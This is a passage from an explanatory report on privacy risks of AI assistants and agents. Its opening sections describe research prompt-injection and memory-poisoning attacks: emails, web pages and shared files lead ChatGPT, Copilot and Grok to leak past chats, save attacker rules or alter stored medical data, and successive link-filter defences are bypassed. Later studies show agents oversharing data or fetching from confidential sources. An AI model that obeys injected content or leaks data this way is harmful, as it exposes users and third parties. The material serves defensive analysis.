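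CoSnitch also needed one click, but some other attacks needed less from the victim. With ZombieAgent, an attacker sent an email and waited for the user to ask ChatGPT to do any ordinary task involving her inbox. Grok users only had to ask for a summary of a web page. One of Tenable's attacks worked when a user asked ChatGPT a question and its search turned up the attacker's site. Warning users to be careful will not stop attacks like these, because asking the assistant to read something is the normal way to use it.

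SecurityWeek's *Researchers Hack ChatGPT Memories and Web Search Features* reports that OpenAI patched only some of Tenable's findings and that some attacks still worked against GPT-5 at the time. Tenable did not expect anyone to fix prompt injection systematically soon.

### Demonstrations and real thefts

All the cases in the table are demonstrations by researchers. Varonis has seen no evidence that anyone used CoSnitch against real users. Gridinsoft's *Grok Cryptographic Context Injection Could Leak Chat History* describes the Grok attack as a controlled demonstration, with no reported campaign or victim count.

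One claim of real victims lacks support. OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT*, an entry in its AI incident monitor, states that thefts had already occurred before OpenAI's patch, but the entry is labeled "AI generated". Radware's own technical account describes tests and identifies no victims. In a press release, Radware (2026) quoted an executive describing a blind spot "that attackers are already exploiting", but the release's legal notice singles out that remark as a forward-looking statement, subject to risks and uncertainties.

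Criminals are nevertheless developing tools for injecting instructions into agents, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026). Two months later, *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* (Arntz, 2026) reported scam emails aimed at assistants instead of their owners. Both reports suggest that future thefts are more likely, but neither describes a successful one.

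In a different kind of breach, reported to Spain's data protection regulator in September 2026, an AI agent allegedly logged in to a system, found a vulnerability and reached personal data (Townsend, 2026, *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator*). The agent was the intruder, rather than a user's own assistant tricked into revealing what the user had told it.

The lack of confirmed thefts is weaker evidence of safety than it might seem. Radware points out that ZombieAgent ran on OpenAI's servers, so the victim's device and her employer's security software would have recorded nothing unusual. A user whose diagnosis leaked this way would probably never connect the leak to a hotel page her agent had read months before.

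### What memory adds

Even if an agent has no memory feature, an attacker can take what the user has said in the current conversation and whatever the agent can reach in connected accounts or past chats. Memory may also add facts from old conversations to the start of each new one. If the agent saved a note in March about the user's epilepsy, a malicious page it reads in October could get the agent to reveal it, even if the user is only looking for a restaurant.

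An attacker can also use an agent's memory to collect facts the user has not yet shared. In 2024, Schwartzman described how one injection could tell ChatGPT to save a certain fact if the user ever mentioned it, and a second could retrieve it weeks later. Radware planted rules in ChatGPT's memory through a single shared file. From then on, ChatGPT saved sensitive information the user shared and carried out the attacker's task before answering each message.

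Planted rules like this could override an agent's decision not to store something. A model that has learned to keep health data out of memory might save it if it mistakes the attacker's rule for the user's wish. A ban on saving identity numbers would be more robust if ordinary software enforced it whenever the model tried to write a note, because hidden text can't change the software's rules.

Varonis found that instructions planted in Copilot's memory survived password changes and remained until the user deleted them. People who suspect a break-in usually change their password first, which would not remove these instructions. UNU notes that most users never review their memory settings.

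An attacker can alter data as well as steal it. Radware also changed a stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice. For the user in the booking example, a false note about her epilepsy drugs could be more dangerous than a leak of the true one.

Several companies' products have such weaknesses. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents in four ways within ten days in July 2026. Their targets included Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, and one method was poisoned memory.

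### How much declining helps

An attacker cannot take data that the agent cannot reach. If the agent saved no note about the brother's HIV medication, an attacker cannot use an injection in October to get that fact from memory, but it may still be elsewhere.

| Where the fact is | Does declining to store it help? | What would remove it from reach |
|---|---|---|
| The current chat | No | Leaving it out of the message |
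| Memory | Yes | Deleting the note, if the agent saved one |
| Past chats | No | Deleting the chat, or using a temporary one |
| Connected mail and files | No | Disconnecting the account |

The attacks on ChatGPT, Copilot Personal and Grok could reach past chats. Connected mail may be worse, because it holds years of information the user never told the assistant. In Varonis's tests, Copilot retrieved emails that contained passwords. If the user's inbox includes a letter from her brother's clinic about his medication, an attacker could still get the letter through an agent that had saved nothing about the medication. Varonis recommends connecting only the services one actively uses, which will probably protect many people more than any rule about what the agent may remember.

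Declining also comes too late to protect the data during the booking itself. The user's whole message is in the agent's context while it reads untrusted hotel pages, so all four items are exposed. The agent may have decided not to use the medication or pass it on, but an injection can change the decision about passing it on. Leaving a fact out of the conversation protects it even if the attacker fools the model completely.

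This makes it more valuable to discourage the user early than it was with an honest airline. It also makes it more urgent for her to change a bank password she has already sent.

### Closing the way out

Limiting where an agent can send data protects every fact it holds, including those the user should not have shared. If the booking agent can contact only the airline and hotel the user has chosen, an instruction to send her data to a stranger's site fails, however convincing it is.

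OpenAI has relied on limits of this kind for years, and researchers keep finding gaps in them. By 2024, ChatGPT would open a web address only if the user's prompt contained that exact address, and Schwartzman found a way around the rule. Tenable defeated a later check on links, and Radware then defeated a stricter rule. OpenAI responded by restricting which links from emails the agent may open, according to Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*. Ars Technica compares such fixes to putting a guardrail on a dangerous bend instead of banking the road. Schwartzman had predicted that the cycle of fixes and workarounds would continue for as long as ChatGPT could open arbitrary addresses.

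Adversa AI argues that developers should build the defence into the software around the model. Its recommendations, as summarized by Paganini (2026), in *Zero-Click Grok Chat History Theft*, include:

- reading untrusted content in a separate context that has no tools or credentials and returns only structured data
- asking the user to approve outgoing requests, with their exact contents on display
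- recording what each tool sent, so that investigators can reconstruct an attack

The requirement for structured data matters because a hotel page reduced to a price, a date and a room type has little space for an instruction, whereas a written summary has plenty. In 2025, ChatGPT used a separate model without access to memories to read web pages, but Tenable still got instructions through to the main model.

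User approval works better for a booking, where the user can check one form before the agent sends it, than for open-ended research. A research agent may load a hundred pages, and the user will soon approve requests without reading them. The bigger limitation is that a useful agent has to send some information to someone, and the recipient may be the attacker.

### Giving each task only the data it needs

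A booking agent must give the airline the user's passport number, so it can't keep everything from outsiders. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* therefore defines an agent as secure if an injection lets an attacker tell apart only those values of the user's data that the attacker could already tell apart through the task itself. An injection that gets the airline the passport number doesn't make the agent insecure, since the airline receives the number in the booking anyway. But the agent is insecure if an injection lets the airline learn whether the user's brother takes medication for HIV or for asthma.

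One way to approach this standard is to remove surplus data before any outsider can speak to the agent. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024), an early design by researchers at Google, tries to do this by dividing the job between two language models. The first, the minimizer, receives the user's task and all her stored data, and selects what the task requires. The second talks to the outside party and receives only that selection.

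The minimizer *M* selects the data *U*min = *M*(*t*, *U*), where *t* is the task and *U* is all the user's data. The outside party's question is not an input, so it cannot influence the selection. An attacker can still deceive the second model, but in the worst case obtains only *U*min. If the outside party legitimately needs other data, as a doctor might, the agent asks the user.

Bagdasarian and colleagues tested the design on 20 invented people, each with 26 facts such as a phone number, medications and religious beliefs. The tasks included booking a restaurant table and preparing for a job interview. The attacker asked a single question containing a false story, such as an invented emergency, to make disclosure seem appropriate. The table below shows the results for Gemini Ultra. The last column applies them to a case where an attacker asks about 20 facts that the agent should withhold.

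| Agent | Private data protected | Expected leaks from 20 facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no attack | 94% | About 1 |
| Ordinary agent, under attack | 45% | 11 |
| AirGapAgent, under attack | 97% | Fewer than 1 |

The restricted agent protected data slightly better under attack than the ordinary agent did without an attack. It was also almost as useful. But the test was easier than real use, because every fact was in a labelled field, whereas real inboxes and chats are untidy, and each attacker could ask only one question.

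The design also assumes that everything in the user's own store is safe, but an inbox contains messages from strangers, and the ZombieAgent attack began with one of these. Both models also receive the task description, so if the user volunteers her bank password in the request, it bypasses the minimizer and reaches the model that talks to outsiders. A developer could fix this by having the minimizer rewrite the request too, for example as "two daytime flights, passport number attached".

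Later work mostly extends the same idea. Lahjouji and Colaco recommend limiting an agent's permissions to the task at hand, because with broader permissions, one compromised step gives access far beyond the request. Kochar and colleagues describe "firewalls" that make outgoing data less specific and force incoming messages into a structure suited to the task. They also list unsolved problems, including how to work out what data is needed for a request made in ordinary language and how to set permissions when nobody knows the requirements at the start.

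### When a form asks for too much

Giving the agent little data is not enough if it can fetch more. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies websites that exploit this ability without prompt injection. The attacker runs an ordinary-looking site and controls only its form, help text and error messages.

Suppose the airline's form requires the brother's date of birth, which the user forgot to include. The agent could ask her or leave the field blank, but it may instead search her inbox, find the date in a letter from his clinic, and read the rest of the letter. If the form also encourages travellers to describe medical needs, the agent may add his medication, even though she never gave it the letter for the booking and her brother never dealt with the airline.

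Cheong and colleagues tested three agent frameworks with six models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on job applications, product returns, travel bookings and medical forms. The rate of unauthorized disclosure averaged about 37%. It fell by more than half when the agent had permission to use a source containing every required answer, so the main cause was required fields that the agent couldn't fill from permitted sources.

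They count any optional field as unauthorized unless the task's success depends on it, so a harmless seat preference could count just as a diagnosis could. The average is therefore a better measure of how readily agents overshare than of how much harm results.

Telling the agents to use only authorized sources gave partial protection, but they completed just 30% of their tasks. Of the completed tasks, 77% still involved a disclosure, or roughly 23% of all attempts. This fits the finding in *The Framing Gap* that instructions to the model are a weak defence.

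Checking the form just before the agent submitted it worked much better. Software inspected each field and removed unauthorized content, which eliminated over 96% of the disclosures without further reducing task success. In the booking, such a check could delete the medication's name from the airline's form even after the agent had read the letter and typed the name in.

The check still needs a correct list of what the user has authorized, and Cheong and colleagues wrote theirs in advance for four known tasks. It also covers only the form, so an injected instruction could still make the agent send the same letter in a web request or save its contents to memory. A booking agent would need limits on those actions too.

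## What does one person's disclosure reveal about others?

The brother in the booking example has never used the agent, yet it could pass the name of his HIV medication to an airline or an attacker. He is a third party, which means that the data describes him or allows inferences about him, but he is not the user. The argument for letting the user decide what to disclose assumes that she bears most of the harm, which is untrue when her data exposes someone else. An agent can usually help her while protecting the other person, mainly by controlling what it saves and who else receives it.

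### How a message can involve someone else

Some data is directly about another person. If a user names her brother's medication, the name describes only him, so she could leave it out and still tell the agent everything about herself.

Some data is about both the user and someone else. If a user lives with her brother, her address is also his. She can't describe a quarrel with her sister over their mother's money without revealing some of her sister's side. Hussain and colleagues mention a journalist who gave a chatbot WhatsApp messages containing other people's information to get help with an article. Removing other people's information from such material would often leave nothing worth discussing.

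Data that describes only the user can also support inferences about someone else. A user who writes "I carry a BRCA1 mutation" reveals a good deal about her sister's risk of cancer. She may easily miss this because her message doesn't mention her sister.

### What a BRCA1 result reveals about a sister

BRCA1 is a gene that helps cells repair damaged DNA. According to the National Cancer Institute's *BRCA Gene Changes*, more than 60% of women who inherit a harmful change in BRCA1 or the related gene BRCA2 will develop breast cancer, compared with about 13% of women in general.

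Harmful BRCA1 mutations are rare. Pujol, Yauy and colleagues (2022), in *Predominance of BRCA2 Mutation and Estrogen Receptor Positivity in Unselected Breast Cancer*, combined data on 238,972 unaffected people and estimated that 0.18% carried one. Before the user says anything, that is roughly her sister's chance too. Once the user says she is a carrier, the chance changes as follows:

1. Everyone has two copies of the gene, one from each parent. The user almost certainly inherited her altered copy from her mother or her father.
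2. That parent normally has one altered copy and one normal copy, and passes one of them at random to each child.
3. A full sister therefore has a one-in-two chance of having received the altered copy. The possibility that the other parent also carries a mutation adds less than a tenth of a percentage point.

MD Anderson's *Hereditary Breast & Ovarian Cancer Syndrome* gives a carrier's siblings the same 50% chance of having the mutation. About 500 of 1,000 full sisters of BRCA1 carriers would have a harmful mutation in that gene, compared with about 2 of 1,000 women chosen at random. The increase is smaller in groups where the mutations are more common, such as people with Ashkenazi Jewish ancestry, for whom *Germline Missense Variants in BRCA1* puts the rate at 1.2%.

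The sister's expected risk of breast cancer also rises. If her risk is equally likely to be 60% or the ordinary 13%, it averages over 36%. A life insurer that learned this might want to charge her more, even if she had never been tested and did not have the mutation.

The chance that a relative is also a carrier roughly halves with each further step through the family, to 25% for an aunt and 12.5% for a first cousin. But if the user adds that her mother tested negative, her father is almost certainly a carrier, even though she has said nothing about him.

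Such inferences are uncertain. If an agent inferred from a user's BRCA1 mutation that the user's sister has it too, and saved that as a fact, it would be wrong about half the time. An agent that recorded the brother as having HIV because of his medication could also be mistaken, since people without the virus take some HIV drugs to avoid catching it.

Sharing can also help the person it exposes. *Talking to Family About Your BRCA Gene Mutation*, from the CDC, the American public health agency, urges carriers to tell their relatives, who can then get tested for the same mutation and take steps to prevent cancer or find it early. An agent should therefore readily help a user write to her sister about her mutation. But the same information could harm the sister if it appeared in a form for her insurer.

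### Interdependent privacy

Researchers call it "interdependent privacy" when one person's privacy depends on what others disclose. *Privacy Dependencies* (Barocas and Levy, 2020) traces this dependence to people's social ties, their similarities and their differences. Natalie Ram's review of the article for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend new work, describes several mechanisms for each. The examples below apply these mechanisms to assistants.

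| Source of the dependence | How it exposes someone | Example with an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Social ties | Data about one person reveals something about a person connected to her | A user pastes in a group chat that includes her friends' messages |
| Similarity | An observer assumes that people who are alike share a trait | A company learns from many nurses' chats how to predict what another nurse will buy |
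| Difference | A disclosure makes someone else stand out | Most applicants for a policy volunteer their health records, so the one who doesn't looks suspicious |

Social ties can also identify a person whom the user never named. An agent might leave out the brother's name to protect him, saving only "User's brother takes HIV medication." But the note is in the user's account, so anyone who knows who she is can probably work out who he is.

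Social custom protects some people's privacy better than others'. A woman who repeats her brother's secret may have to face him afterwards, but people who share their shopping data don't usually feel they have betrayed strangers with similar habits. Barocas and Levy point out that people can barely manage their own privacy, so asking them to protect everyone else's would add to the burden. They look to policy instead, including limits on mass data collection.

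### Does the user wrong the people she exposes?

Munch and Mainz, in *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies*, argue that people generally do not violate others' right to privacy by sharing facts about themselves. They start from the principle that a duty is fair only if the people bound by it can find out what it requires. Speakers usually can't tell what a listener could infer about others, because that depends on what the listener already knows.

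Munch and Mainz give the example of Miles, who is worried about his brother's odd behaviour and talks to a friend about it, taking care to reveal nothing about his brother's health. The friend happens to have read a lot of medical journals and works out a good deal from the description. Munch and Mainz think it would be unfair to call Miles a wrongdoer for an inference he could not reasonably have foreseen.

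They treat genetics as a special case because it is common knowledge that relatives share genes. A man who posts his genetic test online should expect it to reveal his identical twin's result, so he may wrong his twin by posting it. Their argument also does not excuse the user for naming her brother's medication, because they regard passing on someone else's private information as a standard example of a privacy violation.

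The argument does less to excuse companies. Munch and Mainz accept that a database's owner has a duty to guard against outsiders re-identifying people in it, because the owner can learn about that risk and reduce it. An assistant's provider is in a similar position. Miles can't look inside his friend's mind, but a developer can run a model on thousands of invented conversations and record what the model infers about the relatives mentioned in them. The provider should therefore bear more of the duty than a user who is only describing her week.

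### Why people share more than is good for everyone

People's disclosures can add up to harm even if no individual does anything wrong. In *Too Much Data*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) explain why with an example of two users and a company that wants to learn about them. The users' traits are so closely correlated that data about one reveals almost everything relevant about the other. The company values the information about each user at 1. The first user values her privacy at 0.5, and the second values hers at some amount *v*.

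1. The company offers to buy the first user's data. She sells, because any price between 0.5 and 1 leaves both her and the company better off.
2. The company now knows almost everything about the second user, who has agreed to nothing.
3. The second user has almost no privacy left to protect. She will sell her own data for close to zero, however highly she valued it to begin with.
4. Her data in turn reveals the first user, who can no longer charge much either. The company gets both users' data for almost nothing.

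The payments only move money between the parties, so they cancel out. The total gain is 1 − 0.5 from the information about the first user plus 1 − *v* from the information about the second, or 1.5 − *v*. If the second user values her privacy at 4, this is a loss of 2.5, even though both users sold willingly.

The mechanism works because the more others reveal about a person, the less she has left to reveal. In slides from 2021, Acemoglu and colleagues work out a version with noisier data and two users who value privacy equally. Once the correlation between the users exceeds about 0.85, the company pays less for both users' data than it would for one user's.

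A low price for data therefore doesn't show that people care little about privacy, since they may have given up protecting what others have already exposed. Competition between companies doesn't reliably fix this, and sometimes makes it worse.

The model fits assistants fairly well in one respect, since Acemoglu and colleagues count a useful service as a form of payment, and users of a free chatbot get advice in return for what they tell it. But the model doesn't establish that people tell assistants too much, because that depends on how highly third parties value their privacy and how much a provider learns about them, and the model includes no estimate of either. In the model's best outcome, people usually still share a lot of data, and only those whose data would seriously harm others hold back.

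The slides also distinguish prediction from direct exposure, which requires no statistics. About 270,000 Facebook users installed the app that supplied data to Cambridge Analytica, and through them the company got information about some 50 million other people, roughly 185 per user.

Acemoglu and colleagues consider taxing harmful sales of data but find that targeting the tax well would require knowing too much about each person. They also propose an intermediary that transforms the data before the company sees it, removing what it reveals about people who chose not to share and keeping what it reveals about those who did. An agent can do something similar when it writes a note. For example, it could save that the user often books for two travellers and leave out everything about her brother's health.

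### What models can infer from ordinary text

Inference used to require a knowledgeable listener, like Miles's friend, but language models have made it easy. In *Beyond Memorization* (2024), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave models the comments from 520 real Reddit profiles and asked them to guess facts such as the writer's location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and one of its top three guesses was right about 95%. For instance, a complaint about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work pointed to Melbourne, where drivers make that unusual turn.

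Those models are now old. The more recent simulated mental health chats revealed sensitive facts almost every time, which suggests that cautious wording offers little protection.

Models can also attach a name to an anonymous account. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could match profiles belonging to the same person on different sites, such as the forum Hacker News and LinkedIn. At a threshold where 90% of the proposed matches were correct, the method found up to 68% of the true matches, compared with almost none for the best older method.

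These studies concern the people who wrote the text, and a user normally writes less about a colleague than about herself. The colleague may still be easy to identify from a few details. "The only woman on our night shift, back from maternity leave in May" gives no name, but anyone at the workplace would recognize her. Software that masks names before a message leaves the user's device would not change that sentence.

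An agent can also reveal an inference to the user herself. Suppose she had not known about her brother's medication, but found a bottle in his room and asked the agent what the tablets were for. OpenAI's argument that the user already has the information would not apply. Refusing would do little to protect her brother, since she could look up the drug on any pharmacy website. The agent could reasonably say what the drug treats and mention that people take it for more than one reason, without stating any conclusion about him.

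### Can models recognize the other people involved?

Hussain and colleagues built IDP-Bench to test whether language models understand situations in which data concerns several people. They had a model rewrite short descriptions from an earlier privacy test so that they involved joint data, such as group photos, shared calendars and AI-generated meeting notes. After automatic checks, they had 97 scenarios. Each came with a sharing instruction that did not specify what to include or whom it would affect.

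The questions had three levels. Seven asked about basic facts, such as who was sending the data, whom it mainly concerned, who else it concerned and what it would reveal about them. The eighth asked whether the data belonged to several people, and the ninth asked whether sharing it would be appropriate. Hussain and colleagues put five wordings of each question to eight open models from the Qwen and Llama families, collecting 3,880 answers per question. The largest model from each family then graded all the answers, including its own.

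Six of the eight models recognized shared data more than 90% of the time, but the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, did so only 3.7% of the time. The models were much worse at identifying the other people involved, with seven scoring below 74%. The two largest Qwen models were right 91% to 96% of the time about whether sharing was appropriate, but the larger Llama model was right only about 75% of the time.

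The largest Qwen model did well at judging that sharing was wrong, but it correctly identified the other people in less than two-thirds of cases. An agent with that weakness might rightly refuse to send out meeting notes but would struggle to prepare a safe version, because it could not reliably identify whose remarks to remove.

The scores on appropriateness are hard to interpret because the right answer was "no" in every scenario. A model that objected to all sharing would have scored perfectly, even though it would also have objected to the user's letter to her sister about BRCA1. Every scenario was about passing data on, so the test provides no evidence about whether a model should accept the data in the first place. Hussain and colleagues did not test agents that take actions, and they note earlier findings that a model's answers about privacy do not reliably predict what it does. All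 eight models date from 2024, so current ones may well do better.

### What a friend would do

People ask assistants how to support a depressed partner, whether a toddler's rash needs a doctor and how to answer a colleague's rude email. They can't ask these questions without describing the other person. People tell friends such things every day and don't expect them to refuse to talk because the person described hasn't consented. An agent that refused for that reason couldn't give much of the everyday advice people ask for. Refusing would often be worse for the third party too, since a depressed partner is better off if the user learns how to help.

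This is a convincing argument against refusing to listen, but it doesn't justify everything an assistant might do afterwards, because people also expect a friend to keep a confidence. A friend forgets most of the details, whereas a provider has an exact record that a court can order it to produce. A friend may also know the partner and doubt some of the story. An agent has heard only the user's side, so it should advise her on what she describes without declaring what is wrong with her partner.

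Under one possible rule, an agent would use what a user tells it about other people to help her, but would not store it or pass it on. ChatGPT did not work this way when Dash and colleagues studied it. It saved most of its memories without any user request that the researchers could detect. They also trained models to imitate its note-taking, and found that making a note from every message would have revealed even more sensitive information. In most conversations the rule would barely inconvenience the user, because she can mention her partner's depression again when it matters.

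Suppose a user gives an agent the 300 contacts on her phone and asks it to invite 12 of them to dinner. As with the alumni directory, a refusal would protect nobody. The list stays on her phone, and the agent has no reason to remember it. But the agent can't send invitations without giving the guests' addresses to an email service, so the rule has to allow the transfers a task requires. The agent can send the addresses only to that service and hide each guest's address from the others. If an event-planning site offers to import the whole list, the agent should decline, because that would share the details of 288 people who aren't invited. Some entries may be revealing on their own, such as a name followed by "AA sponsor". A brief explanation might also influence what the user does next time. Hussain and colleagues cite research by Franz and Benlian, who found that people disclose less about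 others when they are more aware of the consequences.

Suppose a mother pastes in her six-year-old's medical record and asks what to raise at the next appointment. The child is too young to decide whether to share it, so a parent normally decides for her. Using the record to answer the mother clearly serves the child, and so does passing the relevant facts to the child's doctor. Her school may need to know about a penicillin allergy, but not the rest of the record.

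A ban on storing looks too strict here, because a remembered allergy could prevent a dangerous suggestion a year later. But the child will live with any leak for much longer than her mother. At the invented monthly risk of 0.2% used earlier for the epilepsy note, a note saved when she is six has about a 25% chance of reaching the wrong person by age 18. If the mother asks, the agent could save only the allergy, leaving out the diagnoses, the test results and the family history, which may describe several other relatives.

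An accusation is the most delicate of these cases. Suppose a user says that a colleague, whom she names, has been falsifying his expenses, and she wants help reporting him. The agent should listen, since she may be right and her employer may need to know. The task requires passing the accusation on, so the agent has to be careful about who receives it. A complaint to the compliance department is appropriate, but a web search for the colleague's name and "fraud" would disclose the accusation to a search company that has no part in the matter. The agent can draft most of the complaint without his name, and the user can add it at the end.

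Saving the accusation to memory would be riskier than saving the child's allergy, because the accusation may be false. A note that reads "User's colleague commits fraud" would record her claim as fact, and it could influence the agent months later when she asks for help with his performance review. But she may have a good reason to keep a dated record of what she saw. The agent can help her write one, worded as her own account, in a document she controls. If an investigation clears him, she can correct or delete the document, but she might never think to check the agent's memory.

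## Can an agent tell which data it needs, and what is lost without the rest?

An agent has to know which facts a task needs in order to save only the allergy from a child's medical record, or to keep a brother's medication off an airline's form. Experiments suggest that tasks need far less personal data than people supply, but that models are poor at identifying which data is needed. Leaving data out also makes some advice worse and some tasks fail.

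### Measuring what a prompt needs

Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, turned data minimization into something researchers can measure. They look for the version of a prompt that reveals the least about the user while the model's answer stays good enough. In symbols, they

maximize Priv(τ(x; a)) subject to Util(R(F(τ(x; a)))) ≥ γ.

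Here x is the user's message, a is a list of actions (one for each personal detail), τ(x; a) is the rewritten message and F is the model. R puts the original details back into the model's answer, and γ is the lowest acceptable quality for that answer. A rewritten message doesn't qualify if the answer falls below γ, however little the message reveals.

The step that restores details makes a large practical difference. If a user wants a letter with her name at the bottom, the model can write a placeholder and software can fill in the name afterwards, so the model doesn't need the name.

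Software can treat each detail in one of three ways, ranked here from most to least private:

- **Redact:** replace the detail with a placeholder, so that "New York" becomes a tag meaning "place".
- **Abstract:** make it vaguer, for example "a city in the U.S."
- **Retain:** leave it as it is.

Trying every combination would take too long, so Zhou and colleagues search in order of privacy:

1. The software tests each detail separately, redacting it and then abstracting it while leaving the rest alone. If the answer fails both times, that detail has to stay.
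2. It then tests the most private version of the whole prompt that the separate tests allow.
3. If the answer fails, it creates several new versions, each of which relaxes one detail by one step, and puts them in a queue with the most private at the front.
4. It works through the queue and stops at the first version that passes.

Testing each detail separately isn't enough because a model can often reconstruct one missing detail from the others. In a presentation of the work, Zhou and colleagues give the example of a request for an itinerary covering San Francisco and Yosemite National Park. The model could manage when the software made either name vaguer, but not when it made both vaguer and deleted everything else. The search finally kept Yosemite, made San Francisco and the departure city vaguer, and deleted the state and the dates.

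A small model classified which of two versions was more private. Its choices matched those of human raters 71% of the time, and 89% when at least four-fifths of the raters agreed with each other. GPT-4o evaluated whether answers to open-ended prompts had become worse.

### The booking, rewritten

Suppose the user writes, "Book return flights from Leeds to Lisbon for me, Anna Reed, and my brother Tom, out on 12 May and back on 19 May." She then mentions that she has epilepsy and gives her passport number, the name of Tom's HIV medication and her bank password. The separate tests might go as follows.

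| Detail | Result if redacted | Result if abstracted | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two names | Software restores them on the form | No test needed | Redact |
| Cities and dates | The agent can't search | The agent finds the wrong flights | Retain |
| Passport number | Software restores it on the form | No test needed | Redact |
| Epilepsy | The agent may pick an overnight flight | "Daytime flights" is enough | Abstract |
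| Tom's medication | Same flights | No test needed | Redact |
| Bank password | Same flights | No test needed | Redact |

The model would then receive something like "Book return daytime flights from Leeds to Lisbon for NAME1 and NAME2, out on 12 May and back on 19 May. The passport number is PASSPORT1." Apart from the cities and dates, the original message contains six details, which allow 3^6 = 729 combinations. The search might need to test only this one, because the separate tests have already ruled out redacting the mention of epilepsy.

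An agent needs more precise details to make a booking than to answer the requests Zhou and colleagues used. In one of their examples, a trip from Boston to Rio on April 26 becomes a trip from "a city in the US" in late April. The vaguer version is enough to plan an itinerary but not to buy a ticket.

The method can also miss data that would help the user, because it compares each new answer with the model's answer to the full prompt and so detects only the data the model used. If the model had ignored her epilepsy and chosen a night flight anyway, deleting the epilepsy from the prompt would not have changed the answer, and the search would have classed it as unnecessary.

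### What models need and what they think they need

Zhou and colleagues tested nine models on 533 prompts. Of these, 176 came from ShareGPT and 139 from WildChat, two collections of real conversations with chatbots. Another 108 were medical exam questions from MedQA, and 110 were legal questions from CaseHOLD. The table gives results for the real conversations.

| Model | Redact | Abstract | Retain |
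|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 8.6% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.6% | 9.9% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8% | 11.2% | 14.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.9% | 12.0% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 19.3% | 11.0% | 69.7% |

Out of 100 personal details, GPT-5 needed about six in their original form, while the smallest model needed about 70. A more capable model can apparently manage without details that a weaker one needs. This complicates the legal idea of necessity, which depends on the purpose of the processing, because the same request requires different data depending on which model answers it.

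The 85.7% figure comes from conversations that Zhou and colleagues chose for having at least three kinds of personal data, so there was more to remove than in an average chat. GPT-5 could answer the exam questions with even more of the data removed (97.1%), but models may have memorized the answers in training.

The researchers then asked the models to choose the actions themselves, without a search. The models mostly kept more than GPT-5 had turned out to need. They tended to make details vaguer when they could have deleted them, even after the instructions explained that deletion protects privacy better. Claude models often kept places, times and affiliations. GPT-5 and Exaone, the two models that reason before answering, deleted names and contact details more often.

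Details that were abstracted, or made vaguer, were easier to recover than those that were redacted. When other models tried to guess the hidden details from the remaining text, they recovered 6% to 15% of the abstracted ones, depending on the dataset, and 3% to 8% of the redacted ones. The search doesn't always find the true minimum of data needed either, since some of the models' own choices hid more and still produced a good answer.

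The search can't protect users directly, because it needs the model's answer to the full prompt before it can evaluate shorter ones. A working product would have to predict which details the model needs, and models did this badly. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The newer models may well need even fewer details, but that wouldn't necessarily make them better at predicting which ones.

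### What agents send

An agent judges which data it needs every time it contacts an outside service. AgentDAM, a 2025 test that Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe, checks whether web agents use or disclose private information unnecessarily while completing tasks.

In *ToolMinimize*, Li and Xu (2026) gave three models 20 everyday requests that naturally contained personal details, such as checking the weather near a doctor's office. They examined the tool calls, which are the structured requests an agent sends to services such as a weather site or a calendar. Between 81% and 88% of the calls included at least one detail the service didn't need. When asked to email a manager about a day off, all three models mentioned the user's "severe anxiety and panic attacks since the layoffs".

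Instructions to protect privacy, with examples, reduced the share to 36% for GPT-4o and 50% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only to 76% for Llama 3.3 70B. These models are now several generations old, and 20 requests is a small sample.

An agent can also avoid leaks by saying too little. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) simulated 125 office tasks in which an agent had to pass on four facts and withhold four others that appeared in the same emails, chats and meeting notes. The share of cases in which at least one sensitive fact leaked ranged from 15.8% for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9% for Grok-3 (Grok-4, according to the paper's appendix). But DeepSeek-R1 conveyed only 53% of the facts the recipient needed, compared with 95% for Grok. GPT-5 leaked in 28% of cases and conveyed 93% of the needed facts.

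Telling GPT-5 to withhold sensitive information lowered its violation rate to 21%, but the model then conveyed only 81% of what the recipient needed. Among three sizes of GPT-4.1, the larger models conveyed more of the needed information but also leaked more sensitive information. Larger models may need fewer facts, as Zhou and colleagues found, but still pass on more of them.

In one variation that resembles volunteered data, Fu and colleagues had the user list relevant sources for the agent without first removing anything sensitive. With this extra material, GPT-5's violation rate nearly doubled, and it conveyed fewer of the facts the recipient needed. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced most of them.

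### What agents fetch

Turning data away can backfire if the agent then looks for it somewhere else. *PrivacySkills* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 55 tasks that each lacked one fact, such as the user's arrival terminal. The agent could ask the user, check a public page or open a confidential account. All three gave the same answer, but the account also contained unrelated personal data.

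On average, five models with publicly available weights opened the confidential account in 30% of valid runs. The rate ranged from 10% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to 45% for Google's Gemma 4. When the user couldn't reply, the average rose to 45%. The rate for gpt-oss-120b rose to 42%, so its low rate had depended largely on being able to ask the user. Telling the agents that a request was urgent made almost no difference.

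| Guidance to the agent | Runs that used the confidential account |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| An instruction to prefer the least intrusive source | 29% |
| A label showing how intrusive each source is | 23% |
| Both | 15% |

The instruction alone did little, perhaps because a general principle doesn't help an agent that fails to notice which source is intrusive. The labels supply that information, and the instruction gives the agent a reason to act on it. Biéchy and colleagues tested fairly small models that people can run themselves, so the strongest commercial agents may behave differently.

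When a task needs a fact, accepting it from the user is often more private than looking it up. For example, if a user offers her arrival terminal, the agent should take it. Otherwise, it might later open her travel account to find the terminal and see her passport and payment details there.

### How small failures add up

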